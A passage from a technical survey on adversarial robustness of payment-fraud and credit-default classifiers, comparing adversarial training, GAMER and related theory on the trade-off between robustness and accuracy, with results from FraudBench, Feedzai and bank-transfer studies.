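| Dataset | Records in full | Fraud or default rate | Filtered afterwards | Repaired at each step | Repaired, mutable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
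| Lending Club (loan default) | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 590,540 | 3.5% | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Credit-card set (anonymised) | 284,807 | 0.17% | 0.0 | not tested | not tested |

On Lending Club, the count rises from 3.7 to 2,832.3, about 765 times as many, with no change to the model or the budget. The main obstacle is arithmetic. A loan's monthly instalment follows from the amount borrowed $P$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $t$:

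$$\text{instalment} = \frac{P\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}$$

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,500, the instalment must fall to $315.54. An attack that ignores the formula changes the two numbers independently, so almost every record it produces is invalid and gets filtered out, which makes the model look safe. An attacker who recalculates the instalment after each change keeps the two numbers consistent. A real applicant wouldn't need to do this, because the lender calculates the instalment.

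On Lending Club, restricting the attacker to mutable features increased the number of altered records that fooled the model without breaking any rules. With only the instalment repaired, the attack changed the classification of about 2,830 records, but roughly a quarter of those broke another rule, for example by giving a borrower more open accounts than total accounts. The restriction probably prevented those errors by freezing the fields that the credit bureau supplies. The attack still changed almost as many classifications, so the fields that borrowers control were enough to fool the model.

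The mask had the opposite effect on IEEE-CIS, where it cut successful attacks from 93.7 to 4.3. The network there relied mostly on features outside the attacker's control. Zeng and colleagues conclude that feasibility and attacker capability are separate, and that a test has to specify both.

The low count on IEEE-CIS also depends on the distance budget. FraudBench represents a card type as a row of zeros with a single 1. With a limit of 0.1, the attack can lower that 1 only to 0.9 and raise a 0 only to 0.1. The repair step then restores the largest entry to 1, which is always the original card type, so the attack can never switch to another card, however cheap that would be in practice. Kireev and colleagues let their attacker change three features, including card type, and most of their evasions cost no more than $10. The two results don't conflict, because the attackers could make different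 changes.

### What hardening gained in FraudBench

FraudBench adversarially trained the neural network on records altered by CAPGD and then attacked it under the masked protocol. It used the unconstrained attack on the credit-card set, because that set's features are anonymised and have no meaning that could make a record invalid. The table gives PR-AUC.

| Dataset | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | Hardened, attacked | Robustness gain |
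|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | +0.211 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | +0.041 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | +0.076 |
| Credit-card set | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | −0.018 |

The gain on Lending Club is large and varied little between runs. Random scores would give a PR-AUC of 0.20, the dataset's default rate. The standard network scored 0.105, which means it was ranking defaulters as safer than good borrowers, and hardening prevented this reversal.

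The other gains are less certain. On IEEE-CIS, the standard deviation of scores between runs was 0.033 for the standard network and 0.023 for the hardened one, so three runs can't firmly establish a gain of 0.041. They can't firmly establish the gain on Sparkov either, where the hardened network's standard deviation was 0.052. On the credit-card set, the standard deviation was above 0.2 for both networks, as expected with about ten frauds in each test set. There was no measured gain on that set, but with so much variation, a moderate one couldn't have been detected.

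Oddly, on Lending Club and IEEE-CIS, the hardened network scored higher under attack than the standard network did on clean data. On IEEE-CIS, the attack lowered the standard network's score by only 0.021, but hardening raised the score under attack by 0.041, so it must have done more than undo the attack. Hardening may have improved the network on clean data too, or the network may have learned to recognise CAPGD's alterations, as the Twente networks did with FGSM. The hardened network's clean score would help to separate these explanations, but the defence results don't include it, so they also can't show how much performance on legitimate transactions was lost.

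Training and testing also used the same attack with the same budget, which favours the hardened model. Niewzwaag and colleagues found that protection carried over well between gradient-based attacks but poorly to salt-and-pepper noise.

FraudBench has no results for hardened tree models, although many firms use them to detect fraud. CAPGD needs gradients, so FraudBench tested the tree model XGBoost mainly with Square Attack, a black-box random search, and only under the unconstrained and filtering protocols. The ranking of models on IEEE-CIS reversed between these two protocols. Under the unconstrained attack, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC (0.109) and XGBoost the lowest (0.037). After filtering, XGBoost had the highest (0.548) and the neural network the lowest (0.432). The filtered ranking is no more reliable than the unconstrained one, because filtering had made an attack look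 weak on Lending Club when it wasn't.

Measured robustness can also collapse under a stronger attack. On the credit-card set, XGBoost kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack but fell to 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's decisions. HopSkipJump may have made larger changes to the records, since it searches for the nearest record across the decision boundary and doesn't work within a fixed limit on the size of changes as Square Attack does.

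### The objection that protection is only local

Tan and colleagues argue that adversarial training is unsuitable for payment fraud. It protects a model against frauds similar to those it has seen, but fraudsters can make larger changes, such as transferring a very different sum, registering a company with more capital, or waiting months before using an account.

They support this with a bound on how much of the space of possible transactions a training set can cover. If each of $N$ examples covers a cube with side $s$, and each of $d$ features has a range of 1, the covered share is at most $N s^d$. With 16,000 examples and $s = 0.1$, the bound allows full coverage for four features but less than two millionths of the space for ten, and the firm in their study uses 302 features.

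The bound is correct, but it also applies to ordinary training, and standard classifiers still detect frauds that aren't near any earlier example. They can do this because real transactions are far from evenly spread and models learn patterns that extend beyond single points. The bound therefore can't show whether adversarial training generalises in the same way, which has to be tested experimentally.

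Their alternative, GAMER, makes falsification a gamble. The system randomly ignores some features, so a fraudster who pays to falsify one may get nothing for it. It uses feature $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \min\left(1, \frac{C_i}{\Delta U_i}\right)$$

where $C_i$ is the cost of falsifying the feature and $\Delta U_i$ is what the fraudster gains from doing so if the system uses it. Features that are expensive to fake stay in use, and cheap ones often drop out. GAMER also keeps a standard model that sees everything. If the standard model flags a payment, the flag stands. Otherwise, the system compares the two models' scores, and if they differ by an unusual amount, it treats the payment as falsified and goes by the model that ignores some features.

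### The attack of January 2023

The study's most valuable evidence comes from a real attack on a large online payment firm. Attacks on the firm's detection system increased sharply from 1 January 2023, and the firm's loss rate doubled that month. Its risk department concluded that fraudsters had found flaws in the system and falsified their transactions to exploit them.

Tan and colleagues trained models on payments between businesses from 7 October to 26 November 2022 and tested them on payments from 28 November to 28 January. The labels came from customer complaints, which numbered 200 to 300 a day among about 110,000 transactions. They compared GAMER with four kinds of adversarial training on TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. The first two used FGSM and PGD. The third, CW, uses an attack that searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify a record. The fourth,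 TRADES, penalises a model when its score for a record differs from its score for an altered version.

The real test set mixes clean and falsified payments, and the adversarial training results don't separate the two. A simulation on the IEEE-CIS dataset separates them, using a simpler neural network and AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks. The table shows both. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is high only when precision and recall are both high.

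| Training method | Real payments: AUC | Real payments: F1 | Simulation: F1, no attack | Simulation: F1, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.751 | 0.550 | 0.830 | 0.032 |
| CW | 0.756 | 0.583 | 0.609 | 0.374 |
| PGD | 0.650 | 0.544 | 0.601 | 0.468 |
| TRADES | 0.594 | 0.537 | 0.592 | 0.475 |
| FGSM | 0.554 | 0.516 | 0.523 | 0.032 |
| GAMER | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.801 | 0.636 |

On the real payments, three of the four hardened models did worse than the standard one, and the fourth did slightly better. GAMER's F1 was 17% higher than that of the best hardened model. The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 67.5%, but this compares GAMER with its own standard component in a day-by-day test using a tree model, LightGBM. The paper gives no adversarial training results for LightGBM, on the grounds that the attacks need gradients. Melo and colleagues' method, which searches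 for changes without gradients, shows that tree models can be adversarially trained too.

These results are bad for adversarial training as the study applied it, but they don't show that it failed because its protection was local. More than half of the test period came before the attacks worsened. In the simulation, hardening lowered F1 by 27% to 37% when there was no attack, and a loss of that size in December could hide a real gain in January. Daily scores would show whether this happened, but the paper gives them only for GAMER and its two components. The standard component's F1 fell after 1 January, while GAMER's and the feature-dropping model's stayed higher.

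The comparison also favours GAMER in two ways. First, GAMER keeps a standard model for payments that look unaltered, whereas each hardened model had to classify every payment alone. A bank could pair a hardened model with a standard one in the same way, but the study didn't test that. Second, GAMER was given information on the cost of falsifying each feature. In the real test, the firm's security experts sorted the 302 features into three price groups. In the simulations with a cost-limited fraudster, GAMER received the fraudster's exact costs. The hardened models received only a distance limit of 50/255, a number from image recognition, where brightness runs from 0 to 255. However, GAMER doesn't need exact costs, since errors of up to 300% lowered its average F1 by only 6.5%.

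### Testing the objection on larger changes

If adversarial training protects only locally, its gain should shrink as attacks move beyond the distance used in training. Another of the study's simulations can be used to check this. A simulated fraudster had a total budget, and each feature had a random price from 1 to about 30. The attack procedure scales each step by the feature's price and later divides by that price, so the prices cancel and every feature can move by the same amount, which is the budget divided by the sum of all prices. The third column below gives that limit, calculated from the average price. The PGD-hardened network had trained on changes of up to about 0.2.

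| Dataset | Attack budget | Largest change per feature (approx.) | Standard: AUC | PGD-hardened: AUC | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card set | 100 | 0.2 | 0.963 | 0.927 | −0.036 |
| Credit-card set | 300 | 0.6 | 0.788 | 0.875 | +0.086 |
| Credit-card set | 500 | 1.1 | 0.661 | 0.831 | +0.170 |
| IEEE-CIS | 20 | 0.007 | 0.908 | 0.761 | −0.147 |
| IEEE-CIS | 60 | 0.02 | 0.763 | 0.743 | −0.020 |
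| IEEE-CIS | 100 | 0.04 | 0.606 | 0.725 | +0.120 |

On the credit-card data, the gain grew as the attack went further outside the training distance. At about five times that distance, the hardened network had an AUC of 0.831, against 0.661 for the standard one. On IEEE-CIS, every attack stayed well inside the training distance, and hardening reduced performance at all but the two largest budgets tested. The network had been trained on changes at least five times larger than any in these attacks, and had become much less accurate on nearly unaltered records. On both datasets, hardening did harm when the changes were small, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts.

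These attacks spread small changes across every feature, so this doesn't refute the objection. A fraudster who buys a six-month-old account makes one large change and leaves the other features alone. The simulation doesn't test that kind of attack, which is the kind Tan and colleagues have in mind.

### Budgets based on the criminal's expense

Large single changes are a problem for a budget that limits distance, but not for one that limits the fraudster's spending. An extra six months of account history may be a huge distance in the data, yet it costs about $21 at the prices above. Training against everything a fraudster could buy for $21 would cover this change, along with cheap changes of device or card. Kireev and colleagues' method doesn't limit how far a value can move, so it isn't undermined by real falsification being "unrestricted". Tan and colleagues cite this work but didn't test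 the method.

The defender needs only a lower bound on prices, because a model that withstands an attacker who pays the estimated prices also withstands one who pays more. Overestimating them is dangerous. This kind of training protects only up to the budget the defender assumed, and a fraudster who finds a cheaper supplier of aged accounts can do more with the same money.

A model that ignores every mutable feature is immune to changes in those features, so a hardened model is worth having only if it is more accurate than this model. On a test where guessing scores 50%, Kireev and colleagues found that ignoring the three mutable features in IEEE-CIS lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%. On a set of home-loan applications, where applicants could influence 28 of 33 features, ignoring those 28 lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%. When they hardened models on IEEE-CIS against an attacker with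 a $30 budget, the models lost so much accuracy that ignoring the features was the better choice.

GAMER partly applies the same idea. In the real test, it used the features in the cheapest group 65% of the time and those in the most expensive group 90% of the time. It therefore also depends on estimates of what evasion costs, and its advantage over distance-based training is partly a reason to use such estimates in adversarial training too.

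Higher costs can also deter attacks altogether, an effect that comparisons against a fixed attacker can't measure. Tan and colleagues estimate that fraudsters' costs rose by about 20% after the firm deployed GAMER, and daily attempts fell by 10–20%. Regulatory data indicated that the attackers had moved to other payment platforms.

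## Why robustness can cost accuracy, and when it need not

Some of the inputs that criminals can change are also among the best evidence against criminals who change nothing. A thief who spends €2,000 on a card that normally pays for groceries stands out by the amount. If a bank hardens its classifier against thieves who spend less to avoid notice, the classifier has to give high amounts less weight, and it may then miss the careless thief. The argument has four premises:

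1. Some features are both predictive and mutable.
2. A model that still catches crimes after criminals change those features must rely on them less.
3. The rest of the record doesn't supply the information that the model gives up.
4. The standard model was making good use of that information.

If all four hold, the hardened model catches fewer unaltered crimes at the same false positive rate.

Kireev and colleagues found evidence that some features are predictive, mutable and hard to replace. Their model lost seven points of accuracy when it ignored three mutable features of online payments. But models differ in how much they depend on such features. The network that Zeng and colleagues tested on the same payments relied mostly on features the attacker couldn't control, so hardening it put less of its accuracy at risk.

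### Robust and non-robust features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known version of this argument, using an invented dataset with two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. One feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the other $d$ features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, any one of these weak features predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign of their average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

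An attacker who shifts every feature by $2\eta$, or 0.06, moves the weak features' mean from 0.03 to −0.03, so their average points to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 hardly affects it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

No classifier can achieve both results. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier misclassifies a share $\delta$ of clean records, its accuracy under this attack is at most $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data therefore gets at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% gets at most 76%. The limit follows from the data themselves, so a larger training set doesn't raise it. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), Ilyas and colleagues later explained the conflict in image models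 the same way, by showing that some features help classify clean pictures but are sensitive to small changes.

### Two parts of the error under attack

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

The natural error is the share of records the classifier gets wrong before anyone alters them. The boundary error is the share of records it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

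They illustrate the conflict with the line from 0 to 1, divided into intervals of length $\varepsilon$ that alternate between the two classes. A classifier that labels every interval correctly has no natural error, but every point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that puts everything in one class has no boundary, so its error is 50% with or without an attack.

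Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\left[\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) + \max_{X'} \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\right]$$

The score $f(X)$ is positive for one class and negative for the other, and the label $Y$ is +1 or −1. $X'$ is an altered version of $X$ within the budget, and $\phi$ is a loss that shrinks as its argument grows. The first term penalises scores that disagree with the label, and the second penalises scores that change sign when somebody alters the record. Raising $\lambda$ shifts the weight from robustness to accuracy on clean data, and the formula of Mądry and colleagues has no parameter for this.

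### A worked example with two features

Suppose a bank scores payments on two independent features, scaled so that honest payments have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on each. A thief can change the first feature, the amount relative to the cardholder's habits, but not the second, the terminal's recent fraud record. Frauds have means of 2.4 and 1.8, with the same variance. If the thief can lower the first feature by 1.5, altered frauds have means of 0.9 and 1.8.

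For any fixed false positive rate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, says that the highest recall comes from ranking payments by how much likelier they are under fraud than under honest use. With these distributions, that ranking is a weighted sum of the features, with weights proportional to the fraud means. If the squares of the weights $w$ add up to 1, honest scores also have a variance of 1, and a 1% false positive rate puts the threshold at 2.326. For frauds with mean $m$:

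$$\text{recall} = \Phi(w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 - 2.326)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The standard model has weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The average clean fraud scores $0.8 \times 2.4 + 0.6 \times 1.8 = 3.0$, so recall is $\Phi(0.674)$, or 75%. The attack lowers the average score by $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$, to 1.8, which reduces recall to 30%.

The best hardened model treats 0.9 and 1.8 as the fraud means, which gives weights of 0.447 and 0.894. The average fraud scores 2.68 when clean and 2.01 when altered, so the model catches 64% of clean frauds and 38% of altered ones. Models between and beyond these two give other combinations:

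| Weight on mutable feature | Weight on fixed feature | Recall, clean | Recall, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (standard) | 0.60 | 75% | 30% |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 74% | 34% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 71% | 36% |
| 0.45 (best hardened) | 0.89 | 64% | 38% |
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 30% |

The first steps toward robustness sacrifice little recall on clean frauds. Equal weights lower it by one point and raise recall on altered frauds by four, while the last step to the best hardened model loses seven points on clean frauds to gain about one on altered ones. Ignoring the amount, which is the mutable feature, is the worst choice in the table because even an altered amount carries some evidence of fraud.

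Under Zhang and colleagues' division of error, the standard model's 70% miss rate under attack consists of 25% of frauds that it would have missed anyway and 45% that it misses only because they were altered. The best hardened model misses 62%, because the second group falls to 26% while the first rises to 36%.

To catch 75% of clean frauds with the hardened model, the bank must lower the threshold to 2.01, which raises the false positive rate to 2.2%. In the earlier example of a firm with 998,000 honest payments, the model would wrongly flag about 12,000 more. It would then catch 50% of altered frauds. But at the same false positive rate, the standard model would also improve, catching 84% of clean frauds and 42% of altered ones.

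No other classifier, however complex, can catch more than 38% of frauds under this attack at a 1% false positive rate. The attacker can always produce frauds with means of 0.9 and 1.8, and the weighted sum is the best possible test against those. Only a classifier that makes practically the same decisions as the standard model can match its 75% on clean frauds, so the loss in this example is unavoidable.

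### When only criminals alter their inputs

Image classifiers usually face attacks on every class, so standard adversarial training alters every example. Doing the same with payments can greatly reduce recall. If training also raised the first feature, the amount, by 1.5 for honest payments, their mean would become 1.5, above the 0.9 of altered frauds. High amounts would then seem to indicate honesty, and the best model for that training problem would ignore the amount, as in the last row of the table. The bank would lose 45 points of recall on clean frauds and gain nothing under attack. If the bank alters only the frauds, the model can keep using the amount.

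Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, study this kind of one-sided attack, including in financial fraud. They point out that changing the threshold alone can then trade accuracy on legitimate transactions for robustness on criminal ones. At the extreme, a system that flags everything is impossible to evade but useless. In the two-feature example, if the bank accepts a false positive rate of 1.7%, the standard model catches 38% of altered frauds, the same as the hardened model, and 81% of unaltered ones. Hardening is therefore most useful to an institution that can't accept more false positives.

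### When fraud is rare

Rarity adds a trade-off of its own, which Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, worked out exactly. In their model, frauds centre on a point $\mu$ and honest payments on $-\mu$, with the same noise in every direction. The attacker can move a record of either class by up to $\varepsilon$ in any direction. If a share $\pi$ of payments are fraudulent, the classifier with the fewest errors under attack flags a payment $x$ when:

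$$\mu^{\top}x > \frac{1}{2\,(1-\varepsilon/\lVert\mu\rVert)}\,\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

When fraudulent and legitimate payments are equally common, the logarithm is zero, so the attack budget does not affect the threshold and the same classifier is best with or without an attack. When fraud is rare, the logarithm is positive, and a larger budget raises the threshold. Far more legitimate payments than frauds lie near the boundary, so the best way to reduce total errors under attack is to move the boundary towards the frauds.

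This can make the rare class less robust than before. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, prove this for a similar model. They also used PGD to train an image classifier on ten classes, the largest 50 times the size of the smallest. It recognised 12.7% of clean images from the rarer classes and 1.0% of altered ones. When they also trained the classifier to imitate a second network trained on a balanced sample, those figures rose to 73.8% and 36.9%.

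In both theories, however, only the threshold changes, and the features keep the same relative weights. If a bank reset both models to a 1% false positive rate, it would have two identical classifiers, with the same accuracy on clean data and the same robustness.

The two-feature example has both effects. Suppose 0.2% of payments are fraudulent and each model uses the threshold that minimises its total errors in training. The standard model then catches 28% of clean frauds and 4% of altered ones. The hardened model catches 8% and 2%, so it looks worse even under the attack it was trained to resist. When both thresholds are set to give a 1% false positive rate, the hardened model catches 38% of altered frauds and the standard model catches 30%. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) proposes correcting the skew during training by using a different attack strength for each class, but a bank that sets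 its own threshold can correct this effect after training.

### When features differ in noise

Resetting the threshold can't remove a loss that comes from changed weights. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, shows when the weights change even though every feature is mutable. The paper studies transformers that learn a new classification task from examples in their input. For equally common classes and independent features, the best robust classifier gives feature $i$ a weight of

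$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the strength of its signal, $\lambda_i$ is its variance, and $\tau$ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. A standard model relies heavily on features with little noise. An attacker can swamp such a feature with a small change, so the robust model gives it less weight. If two features have equal signals and variances of 1 and 0.01, the standard model gives the quieter one 100 times the weight, but with $\tau=0.1$ the ratio falls to 10.

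Kumano proves that adversarial training loses no accuracy on clean data if all the informative features are equally noisy. Otherwise some loss remains, even with unlimited data. The two features in the worked example are equally noisy, so there would be no loss if the thief could change both within a shared distance budget. The 11-point loss arises because the thief can change the amount but not the terminal's record. Payment data nearly always include both changeable and fixed features, so this loss is hard to avoid when the changeable ones help detect fraud.

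### Classes that are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that robustness and accuracy need not conflict, and that a robust model need not rely less on features an attacker can change. If records of different classes are always at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, an attacker who can move a record by at most $\varepsilon$ can't carry it past the midpoint between them. A classifier that assigns each record to the nearer class is then right on all records, clean or altered.

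They measured the distances between images from different classes in four datasets. Apart from a few duplicate or noisy pictures, even the closest pair was at least three times as far apart as the usual attack size. Classes are not separated like this in the two-feature example or in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, whose normal distributions overlap.

Fraud detection needs less separation between the classes, since only criminals alter their transactions to avoid detection. If every honest payment were more than $\varepsilon$ away from any possible criminal record, a bank could flag everything within $\varepsilon$ of such a record without flagging an honest payment. Even this weaker condition is implausible for payments, because a thief can buy the same item at the same shop as the cardholder would, and the two records may be identical in every field the bank sees. Before any attack,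 the standard model of Melo and colleagues caught only 58% of frauds at a 1% false positive rate, as one would expect if the classes overlap. In money laundering, the label records an officer's suspicion, so two nearly identical clients can have different labels. Yang and colleagues warn that identifying criminal activity requires a much broader kind of robustness than their experiments cover.

### More flexible models

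A related objection is that the tradeoff comes from using simple models. A linear model has to give a feature the attacker can change the same weight everywhere, while a flexible model could use that feature only where the attacker can't exploit it. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, trace this view to Nakkiran and support it with a bound. If the decision boundary can take any shape, the best robust boundary lies within a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$ of the best ordinary boundary when the ordinary boundary is smooth, and within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when it may have corners.

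The bound is reassuring for small changes to records. It is less reassuring for fraud, because the thief in the example moves a feature by one and a half standard deviations, and a small shift of the boundary can matter a great deal at a 1% false positive rate. To extend the result to a finite training set, Morris and colleagues also need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ records, where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ lies between 1.5 and 3. With ten features and a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is at least $10^{15}$ records. A flexible model may do well with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In the two-feature example, flexibility can't help because the best possible classifier is already linear.

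### Too little data

Adversarial training can improve accuracy on clean data when there are few training examples. Tsipras and colleagues found this most clearly on handwritten digits. A standard model trained on a small sample picks up accidental patterns, and training on altered examples reduces its reliance on them, which is a form of regularisation. The benefit shrank and then became a loss as they added training images. It is plausible that standard fraud models also make poor use of the features that fraudsters can change, because a bank with millions of payments may still have only a few thousand frauds to learn from.

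Scarce data can also increase the loss of accuracy, since robust models need more examples. In one of Kumano's settings with $d$ features, a standard classifier needs only one example to come within a fixed margin of its best possible error, while a robust one needs a number that grows with $\sqrt{d}$. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that the gap in clean error between robust and standard models narrows as the training set grows. If scarce data is the only cause of the gap, a robust model trained on enough data doesn't have to be less accurate than a standard one.

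The extra examples don't always need labels. In robust self-training, a standard model labels a large pool of unlabelled records, and the robust model trains on those as well. In the 2019 paper, this almost eliminated the trade-off on an artificial problem. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that it removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise, and combines it with TRADES for neural networks. *Robust Alignment* (2026) finds that, for normally distributed classes, on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ unlabelled examples can close the gap.

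Banks have plenty of unlabelled payments, but using a standard model to label them is risky. The standard model in the earlier million-transaction example has a precision of 10.4%, so if its alerts became fraud labels, about nine in ten of those labels would be wrong. Using its scores as probabilities would be safer. More data would not reduce the 11-point loss in the two-feature example, because that example already assumes the bank knows both distributions exactly.

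### Better training methods

Yang and colleagues attribute much of the accuracy loss in image models to how researchers train them. On one dataset, their adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of its training pictures but only 83.5% of new ones, compared with 93.8% of new ones for a standard network. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one of them. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised the accuracy of a network trained with TRADES, an adversarial training method, from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean pictures and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. The standard network with dropout reached 96.7% on clean pictures.

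Six years later, the gap in image models remains. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models from a public leaderboard with standard ones. Hardened models that could be matched to a standard model with exactly the same architecture were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures, depending on the benchmark. Only two beat their matched standard model, each by about 0.4 points. On the benchmark with the most entries, the model that came closest to the best standard classifier combined a robust classifier with a non-robust one.

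For fraud models, this objection is partly right. A method that alters honest payments, or prepares for much larger changes than criminals make, gives up more information than robustness requires. In experiments on fraud models, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered data in some cases but not in others. But a better method can only remove the avoidable part of the loss. In the two-feature example, a badly trained model might catch 50% of unaltered frauds, and better training could raise that to 64% without catching fewer altered ones. Going beyond 64% would mean catching fewer altered frauds.

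## Results for payment-fraud and credit classifiers

In 2023, Melo and colleagues at Feedzai ran the most direct test of adversarial training on real card payments. They used data from a payment-processing network and LightGBM, a program that builds boosted decision trees. Other teams have tested bank transfers, online payments, loans and business registrations. The studies use different attacks and measures, so percentage losses may not be comparable between them.

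### Boosted trees on 34 million card payments

The Feedzai team kept only payments made without the physical card, mostly online, because fraud is more common among them. That left about 34 million payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. The team trained the model on the first ten weeks of data, validated it on the next four, and tested it on the last six.

The network's true fraud rate is lower than 1.2%, because the sample includes every card with fraud but only one in twenty cards without. The true rate could be as low as 0.06%. At that rate, the standard model's recall of 58% at a 1% false positive rate would mean a precision of about 3%.

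To set the attack budget, the team interviewed fraud experts and assigned each change a point value, scaled so that making every change in full uses 100 points.

| Change to the payment | Price in points |
|---|---|
| Disguise the network address | 3 |
| Fake the location | 4 |
| Shift the time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Change the amount, to between 2% and five times the original | up to 26 |
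| Use another card with the same characteristics | 33 |
| Use a completely different card | 49 |

Lowering the transaction amount uses points because the fraudster earns less from a card that will soon stop working. Raising it also uses points because finding out what gets through may use up several cards. With a budget of 30 points, the fraudster can disguise the address and location and spend 23 points on changing the amount, but can't change cards. A budget of 65 covers a completely different card and both disguises, with 9 points left over. Melo and colleagues call the point values illustrative, and nobody has converted them into euros.

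### How a changed card or amount reaches the features

The training program makes each change and updates the model's roughly 250 engineered features in a fixed order. It replaces the card, address and location details, then shifts the time, changes the amount, and resets the old card's totals.

Suppose a €100 payment is a stolen card's ninth in an hour, and the thief switches to a different card. The hourly payment count recorded for the card drops from nine to one, and the hourly spending drops to €100. The issuer and other card details all come from one real card picked at random, because these fields depend on each other and an arbitrary combination might not exist on any real card. The shop's totals stay the same. Features built on other features, such as how far the amount is from the card's weekly average, are calculated last.

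Changing a payment's time is harder, because it changes which other payments fall into the last hour or week. One payment more or less hardly affects busy totals, such as a large shop's payments over a month, so the program looks up the average value at the new hour. For a single card's totals, it uses small regression models that the team trained on exact totals for payments shifted by anything from a minute to a week. The team dropped the features that were too hard to estimate this way, and the standard model did about as well without them.

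The new card starts with an empty history. This simplification may matter, because a real stolen card has a history of its owner's payments, and the thief's payment may not fit that pattern.

### What hardening cost and saved at Feedzai

In validation, hardening lowered partial AUC on clean data by about 0.005, or 1%, when the budget was 30 and 5% of the training frauds were altered. Altering more of the frauds made the model robust sooner, but the final model was no more robust and its partial AUC on clean data fell further.

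The loss on clean data was larger in the test weeks, between 4% and 7%, and was greatest for the models trained on the strongest attacks. Even the smallest loss was about four times the validation figure. The team had chosen its settings on the validation weeks, which tends to make validation results look better, and fraud may also have changed by the test weeks. A bank that tests adversarial training only on its validation data could easily underestimate the loss.

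This partial AUC stops at a false positive rate of 1%, so the decline in performance appears as missed fraud, not extra false alarms. Average recall below that limit falls from 0.42 to between 0.39 and 0.40. If payments were spread evenly over the 20 weeks, the test held about 120,000 frauds, and the hardened models would miss roughly 2,100 to 3,600 more of them. With that many frauds, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

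Under moderate attacks, hardening prevented a drop of about 30% in the score. From a score of 0.42, that is about 0.13, or 13 more frauds caught per hundred, averaged over the range below the 1% limit. Under the most aggressive attacks, the standard model did no better than random guessing, while the hardened models remained effective. The gain under moderate attacks was about four to seven times the loss on unaltered payments, but it depends on fraudsters altering their payments.

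Training with a larger attack budget didn't always make the model more robust. The model trained with a budget of 30 resisted small attacks better than those trained with larger budgets, and a budget of 65 gave about the same protection as 82, since both allow a change of card. A bank that expects thieves to adjust amounts and hide their location, but not to swap cards, would do better to train its model against only the first two tactics.

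One weakness of this result is that training and testing used the same kind of search, which tries every change at each step and keeps the one that lowers the score most. The team reran the search against each model, but a different kind of attack might find gaps it misses. The team also kept the tree settings it had tuned for the standard model, so better settings might recover some of the performance lost on unaltered payments. The payments are real, but the alterations to them are simulated. Melo and colleagues suggest a stronger test: harden a model on data from before a known change in criminals' behaviour, then test it on data from afterwards.

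### Bank transfers, where honest customers bore the cost

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) at the Politecnico di Milano found that hardening fraud detectors increased false positives. They hardened six detectors on about 476,000 transfers from an Italian bank, made in 2014 and 2015. The legitimate transfers are real, but nearly all the frauds are synthetic.

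The method takes a legitimate transfer, keeps its amount and time, and changes the receiving account, country, IP address and session. This imitates a thief who has watched the victim's account and can copy the usual amounts and hours, but still has to send the money to a new account, usually from a different device. If the current model classifies the altered transfer as legitimate, that transfer replaces the original in the training set with the label "fraud".

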